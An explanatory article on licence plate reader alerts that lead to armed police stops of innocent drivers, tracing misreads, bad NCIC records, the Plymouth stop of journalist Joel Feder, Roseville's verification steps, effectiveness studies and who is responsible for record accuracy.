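# Automated Alerts That Lead to Armed Police Stops, and Who Answers When They Are Wrong

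## How a plate reading becomes a stop at gunpoint

An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that reads number plates as text and records the time and place. Police use the readers to look for stolen cars, for vehicles linked to crimes and for missing people. The software checks each plate against a hot list of plates police want to find and sends officers an alert, or hit, when it finds a match. Some alerts are for cars that police have no valid reason to stop. Because American officers often approach a suspected stolen car with weapons drawn, a mistyped record or a misread digit can leave an innocent driver facing a gun. Police, vendors, courts and civil liberties groups disagree about who should prevent such stops and who should answer for them.

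Police have used license plate readers since at least the late 1990s, according to CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*, and nearly all large American forces now use them. In a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey that CBS News cites without a year, every police department serving more than a million people reported using readers, as did 90% of sheriff's offices with 500 or more deputies. Flock Safety, the largest US vendor, installs the cameras and runs the software as a subscription service. In The Drive's *Flock’s CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, tells the motoring journalist Joel Feder that Flock is in 7,000 cities, and he wants to reach all 17,000 in the country. The company says 20 billion vehicles pass its cameras every month, according to FOX 9's *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*.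 Motorola Solutions (under the Vigilant name), Axon and Leonardo sell competing systems.

The number of plate-reading cameras varies widely from place to place. Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, has 18. Police in San Mateo County, California, had more than 582 in March 2026, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury's *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026).

### From the camera to the patrol car

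Most plate-reading cameras are fixed at places such as major junctions, highways and the roads into a town, and a few are mounted on patrol cars. They use infrared light to photograph each vehicle as it passes, but do not track it continuously. Optical character recognition software then converts the image of the plate into text. According to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury, the resulting record contains the plate number, a picture of the plate, a wider picture showing the vehicle's make, model and colour, the date and time, and the camera's location and identification number. The record goes immediately to a cloud database, where software compares it with the hot lists.

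Character recognition is probabilistic, and vendors can set how confident the software must be before it sends an alert. Langley illustrated Flock's rule with a hypothetical plate. If the software is 99% confident of the first four characters but only 80% confident of the fifth, it stores the image and sends no alert. He would not give the actual threshold. This kind of filter reduces misreads, which are errors in turning the picture into text. It does not correct errors in the list the plate is checked against, so a perfectly read plate will still match a bad record.

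Most stolen-vehicle hot lists in the United States come from the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that the FBI runs and police agencies across the country fill. Flock, Axon and Leonardo all draw on it, and departments can add local lists. An NCIC entry may concern something other than a stolen car. In their statement to FOX 9, Plymouth's police included stolen plates, property and guns, as well as missing persons, among the reasons for an alert. How much of this information reaches the officer, and how quickly, matters because a missing plate and a missing car call for different responses.

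When the text matches a hot-list entry, an alert appears within moments on the computer in a patrol car or at a dispatch centre. The officer can then make two checks. Plate verification means comparing the actual plate, its issuing state and the vehicle with the entry. Hit confirmation means asking the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the vehicle. Langley said that Flock trains officers to look at the plate themselves and to consult NCIC again. But an officer can still make the stop without verifying the plate or confirming the hit.

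### Why officers draw their guns

Before making a brief investigative stop, US police must have reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to a crime. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Terry v. Ohio* in 1968. An arrest requires probable cause, a stronger basis that means roughly facts that would lead a sensible person to believe the suspect has committed a crime. If officers hold someone at gunpoint or in handcuffs during a stop, a court may decide that the stop had become an arrest and required probable cause.

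Flock says an alert is not probable cause for a stop, as Feder's editor recounted in The Drive's *I Reported on Flock’s Cameras. Now I’m One of the System’s Mistakes*. But a stop requires only reasonable suspicion, and the company's wording leaves open whether an alert meets that lower standard.

Police are more cautious when stopping a suspected stolen car than in an ordinary traffic stop, where one officer walks up to the driver's window. In an audit quoted in Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen*, the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) wrote that officers often respond to an alert with extreme caution or with a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor and order the suspect out of the vehicle. Officers usually draw their weapons during these stops. The inspector general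 added that false positives, alerts on vehicles police have no valid reason to stop, raise the risk of wrongful detention or a confrontation with serious consequences.

Plymouth's police chief explained such tactics to Feder. Car theft is a felony, he said, and statistically the driver will be armed and will try to run, so officers plan to prevent flight and protect themselves. In Feder's account, the chief gave no figures for this, and the assumption would be hard to test on false positives because the people in those cars are not car thieves. The reasoning does explain why officers choose the tactic before they meet the driver, based on the category in the alert. An error earlier in the process therefore determines the level of force before anyone can explain.

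Local practice can also determine whether a false alert leads to a conversation or a stop at gunpoint, even between places a few miles apart. After the stop in Plymouth, one officer told Feder that in Minneapolis "they definitely would've come at you with guns drawn." That was one officer's guess about a neighbouring force, but it fits what the officers told Feder, that departments have different protocols.

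### Four kinds of error

The simplest failure is a misread, in which the camera gets a plate number wrong even though the list it is checked against is accurate. In Española, New Mexico, officers handcuffed a 12-year-old girl after a camera read the final 2 on her older sister's plate as a 7, according to a lawsuit that CBS News describes.

A record can also be wrong or incomplete from the day someone enters it. The alert is then false even though the camera reads the plate correctly and the software correctly compares it with the record. Feder's stop began with a record that lacked two of a plate's seven characters.

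Other records are accurate when entered but later become outdated. Langley's example was a rental car that the agency reports as stolen when a customer fails to return it. The customer brings it back a month later, nobody removes the entry, and the next renter drives a car that police across the country are looking for. *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the LAPD audit found 161 alerts in two months in which officers confirmed that the plate matched the listed one, but investigation then showed that the car was not stolen. Either kind of record error could explain these alerts. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm, keeps a list of such incidents, including an August 2026 stop in which officers drew guns on an innocent person over a vehicle that should not have been in the system.

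Finally, police can draw the wrong conclusion even when the sighting and the record are both accurate. *When Flock Cameras Become Judge and Jury* (2026), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, reports that a man named Parra spent nearly a month in a San Diego jail over an attempted carjacking, although a Flock camera had recorded his car five miles away 23 seconds after the crime. It blames police for relying on the car's appearance and ignoring the timestamp. If this account is accurate, the Flock recording was the evidence that cleared him.

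Some cases fit none of these categories. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a mother and her family, including a six-year-old, face down on hot pavement because their car's Colorado plate matched the Montana plate of a stolen motorcycle. The motorcycle really had been stolen, but the comparison ignored the state and the type of vehicle.

The labels matter because a different party is responsible for each error. A vendor can improve a camera, but only the agency that made a record can correct it. News reports and incident lists often confuse camera errors with record errors. FOX 9 reported that the Flock system misread Feder's plate, and the Institute for Justice also attributed a second stop based on the same record to a misreading. The police documents are evidence against both descriptions.

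### The stop in Plymouth

In June 2026 Feder, director of content at the motoring site The Drive, had a $155,000 Range Rover on loan from Jaguar Land Rover. Cars in the company's press fleet carry New Jersey manufacturer plates with two full-size digits, two much smaller digits, and three full-size letters. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM. The company had reported the loss of another car's plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. On June 24 that record was entered into NCIC as 34 DTM, without the two small digits.

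It is not entirely clear who left out the small digits. Feder and Flock both blame the person who typed the entry. The Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) is less specific. It says the plate "was reported as" 34DTM, which could also mean that a caller read out only the large characters. Either way, the database accepted an incomplete plate number.

It is also unclear whether the plate should have been entered as stolen. NCIC's *License Plate File* (2025) allows an agency to enter a stolen plate only if someone has reported the theft. The incident report refers to a lost plate throughout its account of the photo shoot. Feder later said it made practical sense to treat lost and stolen plates alike, because a lost plate becomes a stolen one if a stranger finds it and screws it onto a car. Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops* (2026) counts the stolen label as a second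 mistake in the entry.

A Flock camera in Plymouth produced the first alert on June 26. An officer searched for the Range Rover but could not find it because Feder kept it in his garage. The second alert came shortly before noon on Sunday, June 28. Feder wrote that police had tracked him for days, and Jalopnik put it at a week, but the record was only four days old when officers stopped him. The dates from police support two alerts, each followed by a search.

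Feder at first believed that the software had failed to register the small 10. Joshua Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, gave him a different explanation, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026). Thomas said that the software had correctly found the characters it was given, 34 DTM, and ignored anything extra, so it would have flagged the plate even if the 10 had been full size. He said police want partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a plate. His account is probably right, because Flock can inspect its own system and admitting that it built the behaviour on purpose does not flatter the company. This makes the problem harder to dismiss, since sharper cameras would not have prevented the alert. A notice that the plate had more characters than the record might have prevented it, and Thomas accepted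 that suggestion as fair feedback.

Before the stop, Officer Max Ganshyn queried NCIC for New Jersey 34DTM and learned that it was a lost manufacturer's plate reported by Los Angeles police, according to his report. That information was useful, but it did not change the plan. The query could not test the match because 34DTM was the text from the alert, and entering it could only bring up the entry that had caused the alert. To test the match, he needed to enter the seven characters on the car's plate, which were legible in the close-up photograph that came with the alert. An officer later showed Feder that photograph on a phone.

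Officers found the Range Rover parked and empty outside a Kohl's and waited for the driver. The chief later told Feder that they had simply missed the 10, and that with more than 8,000 plate formats in the country, he would have missed it too. Feder and his wife got in, and after he had reversed about two feet, four police cars closed in around them in what police call a box and pin. Feder (2026) writes in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates* that officers shouted at him to get out and asked if he was armed while a drone hovered overhead. The officers kept their hands on their holsters but did not draw their guns.

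A check of the vehicle identification number came back clean, but the officers still believed the plates were stolen. Feder resolved the matter by phoning Jaguar Land Rover on a Sunday and reaching the manager of its press fleet, who explained the plate format to Ganshyn. Police closed the incident 80 minutes after opening it. Few drivers could have reached a manufacturer's fleet manager by phone, and Feder was also lucky that one of the officers had heard of his employer.

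### A record that Plymouth could not correct

By then Plymouth's police knew the record was wrong but could not change it, because only the agency that makes an NCIC entry can amend it. Flock lets a department suppress an alert it knows is false, but Langley confirmed that suppressing it in Plymouth would have no effect in Minneapolis. So the officers sent Feder home and told him to leave the car there until the fleet company collected it. Ganshyn advised the fleet manager to contact the LAPD and have the mistake corrected.

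The LAPD was probably the wrong agency. Feder's first article, published on July 8, named the LAPD, as the incident report had. In the later podcast, he said that after a long exchange with the LAPD he had learned the entry came from the Malibu/Lost Hills station of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, a separate force. He repeated this to Langley, who did not dispute it. Jalopnik also names the sheriff's department and says the earlier reports were mistaken, though it may well be relying on Feder. The sheriff's department had not answered Feder's calls, so the one agency that would know has not confirmed his account. The later account is still the better supported of the two, since Feder was deliberately correcting the earlier one and had the most reason to find out. If it is right, police had sent the manufacturer to an agency with no power over the record.

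The entry was still live when it led police in Nebraska to stop Tim Esterdahl, another motoring journalist, in a Range Rover with the plate 34 08 DTM. He had already read Feder's article, so at least ten days had passed since Plymouth's officers identified the mistake. By his own account in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), the stop lasted 90 minutes. Knowing about Feder's case helped him explain himself. The officer could not verify the vehicle's identification number, because the manufacturer had never sold the car and it did not appear in the police computer, but he let Esterdahl go anyway.

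Plymouth's police have pointed out that an officer on routine patrol who typed in the plate by hand would have received the same information from NCIC. That is a fair defence of the camera for a single stop, provided the officer typed 34DTM, as the chief thinks many would. But an officer has to be behind the right car and curious about it to check the plate by hand, so a bad entry may go unnoticed for months. The cameras check every passing plate against that entry. Ganshyn told Feder that four other cars with 34 DTM plates were setting off alerts around Minnesota that same week.

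## The view that an alert is only a lead and the officer is the safeguard

Police agencies and vendors accept that officers will sometimes receive alerts based on misreads or bad records. They argue that an alert only starts an inquiry, that a trained person then checks it against the plate on the car and the current record, and that whoever decides to make a stop is responsible for it. Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025) concedes that the software's reading of a plate "may be incomplete or inaccurate" and tells users to confirm it before they act. The company's article for police customers, *Not All License Plate Readers Are Equal*, similarly says that a plate read can begin an investigation, but that investigators should also look at features such as the vehicle's make before they conclude that they have the right car.

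There are good reasons to leave the decision with the officer, who can see the car, the state that issued its plate and who is inside, and can wait for more information before switching on the lights. The vendor sees none of this and has no power to detain anyone. Police have always worked from imperfect tips. On this view, officers decide how to approach the car, whether the plate number came from a camera or from a witness who misremembered it.

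The argument also explains why police want alerts that may be wrong. Pat Yoes, national president of the Fraternal Order of Police, an organisation of hundreds of thousands of officers, told CBS News that plate readers matter most when there is an immediate threat to life, such as an abduction. Holding back every doubtful match would do the most harm in such cases. If someone always checks the alert before the stop, a false one takes up a few minutes of police time and the driver never hears of it.

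### The vendor's filter

Flock does some of the checking itself, using the confidence filter that Langley described to The Drive. One doubtful character is enough to block an alert, so the rule is stricter than one that judges the plate as a whole. Langley's example plate averages about 95% confidence across its characters, but Flock would still not send an alert for it.

How much protection this gives depends on the threshold, because even a small chance of error in each character adds up across a plate. If each of seven characters has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole plate is right is only 93%. At 99.9% per character, it is more than 99%. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more stolen cars. When Feder asked what the threshold was, Langley replied that the number did not matter much and that a figure such as 50% would mean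 little to a listener. He said instead that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. That count excludes errors that officers don't notice.

Without knowing the confidence threshold, a city cannot tell how Flock has balanced missed cars against false alerts. Even a published threshold would need testing on real plates, because the software can assign high confidence to a misread plate.

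Langley said he set a high bar because, even with the training that Flock gives officers, "we know that humans are going to make mistakes." He is therefore less confident in the officer than the "only a lead" argument requires, and he wants the software to be right so often that a skipped check rarely matters. He also said that he could control stops caused by misreads but not NCIC. When the record itself is wrong, as in Plymouth, the officer is the only safeguard left.

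### Six steps in Roseville

The Roseville Police Department, near Sacramento in California, has published a procedure that puts the argument into practice. When an alert arrives, its staff must go through these steps:

1. A dispatcher looks at the captured image and decides whether the plate matches the hot-list entry.
2. The dispatcher contacts the agency that made the entry and asks whether it still wants the vehicle.
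3. If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera last recorded the vehicle.
4. Officers who find it compare the physical plate with the entry.
5. An officer verifies the plate number with dispatch by voice.
6. Officers may stop the vehicle only when the department has confirmed that there is still an active criminal violation associated with it.

If the plate does not match, or the other agency no longer wants the vehicle, officers may not stop it unless they have seen something unrelated to the alert that would justify a stop.

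The procedure has two people read the plate, and the dispatcher reads it from a photograph, without having to drive or watch the suspect. The call to the other agency is needed because reading a plate cannot show that a rental car was returned last month. In Feder's case, a Roseville dispatcher would have been able to compare the seven characters in the photograph with the five in the entry before any officer went looking for the Range Rover. The call alone might not have helped him, because the agency could truthfully have replied that 34 DTM was still on file.

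Roseville reports 1,427 alerts involving stolen or felony vehicles. It classes 71% of them, roughly a thousand, as misreads and says that none of those led to a stop or an arrest. This is good evidence that careful people can catch a lot of camera errors. If the department counted correctly and each misread was an independent test, a procedure that let through many more than three misreads in every thousand would probably have failed at least once.

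However, the department counted its own results, and it does not give the period they cover or name the vendor. The zero also covers only misreads. If a plate was read correctly but its record was outdated, the alert would be among the 416 that Roseville calls correct matches. The department does not report how many of those cars turned out not to be wanted, or how many its officers stopped. The second step should catch outdated records, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

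The result also may not carry over to a department with better cameras. Roseville's dispatchers know that most alerts are misreads, so they have good reason to check each one carefully. When the software is nearly always right, people have less reason to check and may be more prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

Roseville's stated rule is stricter than its procedure. The department says that an alert is never the sole justification for a stop and that officers must establish "independent reasonable suspicion or probable cause." But the last step of that procedure allows a stop once staff have confirmed the plate and the record, with no separate evidence about the driver. "Independent" seems to mean that people have checked the match, which is still a far better basis for a stop than an unchecked alert.

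### Recovered cars, solved cases and crime rates

Police accept the work of checking alerts because they believe license plate readers catch criminals. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) credits the readers with supporting 208 arrests in 2024 and the recovery of 223 stolen vehicles. The department also believes that the readers helped in a third of the city's 35 homicides, and that it would not have solved four of them otherwise. The readers also helped officers find a missing man with dementia and a suspect wanted for trying to kidnap two children.

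Langley makes a much larger claim, that police solved just over a million crimes with Flock's system last year. Counts like this are hard to interpret, because a plate search may have solved the case or only confirmed what a witness had already told the police. Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University helped oversee a Flock study of the company's effect on solving crime. He now says, in 404 Media's *Researcher Who Oversaw Flock Surveillance Study Now Has Concerns About It*, that he would have done things much differently and that police records are "too varied and incomplete" for meaningful statistical analysis.

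Many of these successes also have little to do with alerts. San Diego's report describes more than 140,000 searches of stored plate data, which played a key role in 294 cases. Langley estimated that a city using Flock only for live alerts, without storing data, would get about half of the system's value. The other half comes from searches, usually by investigators who have time to compare a sighting with other evidence. A homicide that a detective solved this way supports the use of plate readers, but it does not show that sending patrol officers after a car within minutes is worth the risk.

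Controlled studies are a better guide than case counts because they estimate what would have happened without the plate readers. Early studies tested readers mounted on patrol cars. In Mesa, Arizona, Koper, Taylor and Woods ran a randomised experiment over 15 two-week periods. A four-officer squad used plate readers on some stretches of road and typed in plates by hand on others, while a third group of roads had only ordinary patrols. The squad recovered ten stolen vehicles with the readers and five without them. Calls about car theft fell only on the roads where officers typed in plates by hand, and the drop was brief. Calls about drugs fell on the roads with readers. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because each stretch of road had so few crimes.

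Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critique from a libertarian think tank, is sceptical even of the fall in drug crime. The fall appeared in the weeks after the patrols, and drug crime rose on the roads with manual checks, which suggests that some of it had moved. The researchers estimated that this displacement did not cancel out the whole reduction, but not precisely enough to put a figure on it. An earlier randomised trial by Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University found no detectable effect of reader patrols on car theft.

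Fixed cameras, which monitor a road all day, may work differently. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied a large network of them in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to the Reason Foundation, police there solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but the improvement was not distinguishable from chance after the researchers adjusted for differences between cases. In a 2017 study of camera-equipped roadblocks in Buffalo, New York, violent crime fell in a simple before-and-after comparison but rose when the researchers adjusted for the seasons.

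Atlantic City, New Jersey, offered a neater test because it lies on a barrier island, and police used fixed readers to scan every vehicle entering or leaving. *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology* (Shjarback and Sarkos, 2025) compared crime trends before and after the expansion. Shootings, car thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. The paper also found that investigative units may have used the readers more than patrol officers did, which again suggests that alerts were only part of the benefit.

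The Reason Foundation points out that Atlantic City started another crime-fighting programme in the same month, that the study had no comparison city, and that most crime was falling across the country. The last objection does not apply to car theft, which was not falling nationally. The other programme is still a serious alternative explanation for all the results.

The strongest evidence so far comes from a 2026 working paper by Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, who describe it in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. They compared 216 agencies that had installed cameras from one major vendor with about 1,800 that had not. Car theft fell by about 11% in the year after the first camera went live. Other property crime did not fall as much, so a general drop in crime probably doesn't explain the change. Arrests for car theft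 rose, but they began rising before the cameras were running, probably because departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. That push could also account for some of the 11% drop in thefts.

The best study available found no increase in the share of stolen cars that police recovered, although recovered cars came back about six hours sooner. More recoveries are the most direct result a stolen-car alert could produce. Mourtgos and Adams suggest that owners find many stolen cars themselves, while others turn up abandoned or crashed. Some of San Diego's 223 recovered vehicles would presumably have come back without a camera.

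*From Patrol Cars to Poles*, published in the profession's own Police Chief Magazine, credits plate readers with a "dramatic and measurable impact" on crime. *Effectiveness of License Plate Readers for Patrol and Investigations*, a research brief in the same magazine, says that plate readers increase arrests and recoveries but that their wider effects are unclear. The brief is closer to the evidence. Fixed cameras probably reduce car theft somewhat, but the evidence that they reduce other crimes is weak. Nothing in these studies suggests that the benefit depends on stopping cars before anyone has checked the alert, so a department could adopt Roseville's procedure without losing much of the benefit.

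### When every officer has to check every time

Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate whom officers held at gunpoint in 2018 after a license plate reader flagged his car as stolen, agrees that people must check alerts. He told CBS News that this is still not enough, because a plate can match an entry that is wrong. The 161 false alerts in the Los Angeles audit support him, since officers had compared the plates as Flock asks and the alerts were still false. Roseville's call to the other agency addresses this weakness, but a department that only compares plates has no protection against wrong entries.

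People also fail to check alerts, or check them badly. The Institute for Justice attributes about a third of the wrongful stops it has identified to machine errors and the rest to human ones, including officers misinterpreting plate-reader data. Its list includes only cases that became public, so the proportions may not hold generally, but it does show that the supposed safeguard is itself a common source of failure. Flock Safety's *LPR Alert Management* warns police commanders that treating every alert the same "creates fatigue" and advises them to rank alerts by risk and audit old entries.

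Wrongful stops can be rare in a single town and still happen regularly across the country, even if officers almost always check alerts properly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that officers properly check 999 of every 1,000 false alerts. A town that receives 20 false alerts a year would expect to act on one without a proper check about once every 50 years, and its chief could honestly say that the system works. If police across the country received 100,000 false alerts a year, they would act on about 100 of them without a proper check.

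The "only a lead" argument would be stronger if someone made officers confirm alerts. Flock's policy says users "should" confirm a reading, and the company encourages customers to adopt a use policy and add their own training, but it requires neither as a condition of receiving alerts. Responsibility can also shift away from the officer after a stop. When police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, drew guns on a woman because of an outdated entry, their chief said they had not stopped the wrong vehicle and referred questions to the Milwaukee police, who had made the entry, according to Focal News' *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026).

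Langley defends this arrangement by saying that local decisions should stay local. But drivers cross city limits, and Roseville's six steps protect them only in Roseville. An officer in the next town may see the same alert and make no call.

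## The view that records and software must meet a standard before an alert is sent

This view places the duty earlier, on the agencies that enter and keep hot-list records and on the companies whose software matches plates against them. Its main argument is that correcting a bad record protects drivers everywhere, while a rule for officers protects them only in the towns that follow it. If a returned rental car is still listed as stolen, an officer who checks its plate will find a match. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), counted slow updates among the conditions outside an officer's control that can lead to a wrongful stop.

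Langley shares part of this view. He told The Drive that the biggest problem in Feder's case was NCIC and its "archaic" structure. He is right that Flock did not write the bad record, but blaming NCIC also serves the interests of a company whose cameras produced the alert. The same argument applies to Flock, because the company decides what its software treats as a match.

Police departments were slow to treat bad records as their own problem. The International Association of Chiefs of Police surveyed 40 agencies with plate readers for its 2012 guide, *Automated License Plate Recognition Systems*. Twenty-five had a policy on the readers or were working on one. Seventeen of those policies covered who could see the data, and only four covered its quality.

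### Entering a stolen car

The rules for these records are in the FBI's NCIC operating manual, which Utah's criminal justice information system (UCJIS) posts online. The most relevant chapters are the UCJIS *Introduction* (2026) and the UCJIS *Vehicle File* (2026). The agency that took the theft report normally enters the car. The agency that makes the entry is responsible for its accuracy and must keep the report on file. When a customer is late returning a car, the rental company cannot have it listed until someone files an official theft report or a complaint leads to a warrant.

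Each stolen-car entry needs the vehicle's year, make and body style, the date of the theft, a case number and at least one identifying number. That can be the plate, the vehicle identification number (VIN) or a number the owner has marked on the vehicle. An entry with a plate must also give the plate's state, type and expiration year. A second person has to check the entry, and staff should compare it with motor vehicle registration records if they can.

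Good rules for entering records can prevent a false alert before any camera is involved. Suppose a thief takes only the front plate from a car in a state that issues two. The owner still has a rear plate with the same number, so if the agency entered that number as stolen, cameras would flag the owner's car. Under the NCIC rules for stolen plates, the agency may enter the number only after the owner assures it that nobody will use the remaining plate on a vehicle.

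The computer catches some typing errors but not others. A modern VIN contains a check digit, calculated from the other characters, and NCIC rejects a VIN if the digit is wrong. Plates have no check digit, and the plate field for vehicles accepts any one to ten letters and numbers, so the computer would accept a partial plate such as 34DTM. The FBI tells agencies never to enter a partial plate in that field, but relies on people to notice one.

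NCIC also changes every letter O to a zero. Software that checks plates against its records must therefore treat the two characters as the same or miss every stolen car with an O on its plate. If a state has issued both versions of a number, even a perfect camera could flag the wrong car. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, complains that drivers have to prove their innocence "because a camera couldn't tell a zero from an O." In Morristown, Tennessee, in 2024, officers held two grandparents at gunpoint in front of their three-year-old granddaughter. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) attributes the stop to a camera confusing O with 0, but if the entry came from NCIC, a better camera might not have prevented it.

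### From the FBI's file to the camera

Plate readers have traditionally checked plates against a copy of the list, loaded in advance, rather than against NCIC itself. According to an older article in Police Magazine, one reader might send as many queries as all of a state's regular users combined, and the state computer that passes queries to NCIC would become a bottleneck. Because readers use a copy, a record that an agency has deleted can keep producing alerts until the next copy is loaded.

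In the 2012 survey, 43% of agencies updated their lists once a day, and 38% carried them to the patrol car on a USB drive. Minnesota released its state file at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m., according to a 2009 document published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group. USB drives matter less now that cameras are online, but the delay may remain. An undated Flock Safety page describes the company's NCIC feed as updated daily. If that is still true, a deleted record could keep causing alerts for up to 24 hours.

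The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Field Protocols* require deputies to load fresh hot-list data before they take out a car with a plate reader, to avoid stops based on outdated information. When an alert comes in, deputies must also confirm that it is still active before the stop, if it is safe to do so. One way is to run the plate through the patrol car's computer.

That query will catch an outdated copy, because the live database no longer holds the record, but it will miss a record that the entering agency has forgotten to remove. Checking NCIC again, as Flock advises, protects an officer against a copy that is hours out of date. But a returned rental car can stay on the list for weeks, and only the agency that made the entry can find out that the car is back.

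### Ten minutes to confirm a hit

Hit confirmation requires the officer's agency to ask whether the theft report is still outstanding, check that the vehicle is the one in the record, and arrange its return to the owner. The agency that entered the record must have someone available 24 hours a day or an arrangement for calls after hours. It has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. Officers should mark a request as urgent when the hit is their only basis for detaining someone.

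The entering agency can meet the deadline by telling the requesting agency how much longer it needs. If it does not reply, the requesting agency sends a second message with copies to officials in both states. The official responsible for the entering agency must then take action, which the FBI says "must include canceling the record." A third unanswered request goes to the FBI.

The rule is less clear about when officers must call. They have to confirm a hit before "any official actions" based on it, and a Department of Justice summary uses nearly the same words. The FBI's examples of official actions include arrests and seizures of property but not traffic stops, although the FBI adds that the list is incomplete, and a driver surrounded by police would probably consider the stop an official action. Elsewhere in the manual, the FBI tells agencies to confirm immediately when "an individual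 is being detained," which suggests that it expects officers to call after making the stop.

On that reading, police could follow the rule and still hold a driver in handcuffs for ten minutes while they waited for an answer. The rule would protect people from a wrongful arrest and from losing their car, but not from a high-risk stop. Roseville's procedure is better because it puts the call before the stop. A ten-minute wait matters little when the car is parked and empty, as Feder's was, but it could let a suspected thief escape if they are driving towards a motorway.

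The FBI also treats old records with more caution than new ones. A confirmed hit soon after a theft may be enough for an arrest, but after two years it is not enough by itself, because the driver may be an innocent buyer. Officers would need to see the date of the theft to apply this distinction. The Office of the Inspector General found that alerts in Los Angeles do not immediately show officers why a plate is on the list.

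### How an entry leaves the list

The entering agency must cancel a record as soon as it has documentation that the record is no longer valid, but this depends on someone telling it. To catch invalid records that remain, the FBI requires validation. When a record is 60 to 90 days old, the entering agency must review it, check the supporting documents and consult the victim or another suitable source. It does this again about once a year, unless its state has chosen to validate vehicle records only once. If the agency fails to certify a record, the record is removed from the system.

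Validation should eventually remove many outdated records, but it is far too slow to protect the next person who rents a car. If a customer returns the car the day after the agency enters it as stolen, the record could be wrong for two or three months before anyone has to check whether the car is still missing.

Brian Hofer's case appears to have started this way. According to the Institute for Justice, police had recovered his rental car after a theft but had not updated the hot list. In November 2018 a Vigilant reader flagged the car in Hercules, California, and officers held Hofer and his brother at gunpoint. In its summary of his lawsuit, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead attributed the stop to a "faulty reading" by the plate reader. It also reported his allegation that officers searched the car without consent.

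The Institute's explanation is probably right. It identifies a specific failure, and the mistakes in the Institute's list tend to be record errors attributed to the camera, as with Feder. If so, the plate reader in Hercules read the plate correctly, and verifying the plate would only have confirmed the match. Calling the agency that entered the record would have helped only if the person who answered could see that police had recovered the car.

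NCIC records expire, though some last for years and Feder and Langley talked in their interview as if they all last forever. Under the UCJIS copy of the manual, a stolen-car record with a VIN stays for the rest of the year of entry plus four more years, so one entered in January 2026 would last until the end of 2030. Local hot lists follow their own rules, which can differ widely even within one county, as the inspector general's review shows for Los Angeles.

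| Entry | When it expires without anyone removing it |
|---|---|
| NCIC stolen car, with a VIN or owner's number | End of the fourth year after the year of entry |
| NCIC stolen car, with neither | 90 days |
| NCIC stolen car that another agency reports as recovered | Ten days after the recovery date |
| California's state list | No automatic expiry |
| Los Angeles police, manual entries | Three days |
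| Los Angeles County sheriff's list | No automatic expiry |
| Custom lists in Flock | A date that the department must set, such as 7, 30 or 90 days |

The three-day limit covers only the entries that the Los Angeles police add by hand to their own list. They put stolen cars on the state list, where a record stays until the agency that entered it removes it. The difference in care between the police and the sheriff's department is therefore smaller than the limit makes it look. The limit is a good rule for short-term lookouts, but it is not evidence that police can manage stolen-car records with a three-day expiry.

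### No federal duty of accuracy

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to keep the records they use in decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. NCIC has been exempt since 2003, when the Justice Department adopted the exemption in its Privacy Act regulations. The department gave two main reasons. The first was that investigators cannot know in advance which information is accurate or relevant, since a detail that looks out of date may become important later. The second was that most NCIC records come from other agencies, so the FBI could not ensure that they all met the standard.

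The argument about investigations is weak for stolen cars. A rumour about a suspect may gain meaning with time, but whether a rental company has its car back is a simple matter of fact. The argument about other agencies is stronger, because the FBI has no way of knowing what happened to a car in Malibu. But that is a reason to make the agency that entered the record responsible for its accuracy, and the Privacy Act's accuracy rule does not bind local police. Even without the exemption, the rule might not cover many stolen-car records, because the Act protects records about individuals.

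The duty in the FBI's own manual remains. The FBI audits each state at least once every three years, using a sample of local agencies, and each state must audit its agencies on the same cycle. These audits can reveal that an agency is careless with its records, but they are not designed to help a driver whose plate is already on the list.

### Silencing an alert in one town

Flock handles a bad record by letting a department silence the alert, but only for itself. Langley gave the example of a stolen-car entry from California that Atlanta police know is already resolved. Atlanta could silence the alert for a year, but every other Flock customer would still receive it.

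The Institute for Justice reports that officers in Colorado mistakenly put three drivers' plate numbers on Flock hot lists, and that police then pulled each driver over repeatedly. The cases were in Jefferson County in August 2025, Boulder County in December 2025 and Cherry Hills in April 2026. The Institute does not specify whether these were local lists or NCIC entries. If they were local, Flock's compulsory expiry date did not come soon enough to prevent the repeated stops. If they were in NCIC, suppression could have helped in only one department at a time. A commuter who passes through ten towns might need ten departments to suppress the alert, and each might learn of the mistake only by stopping the car.

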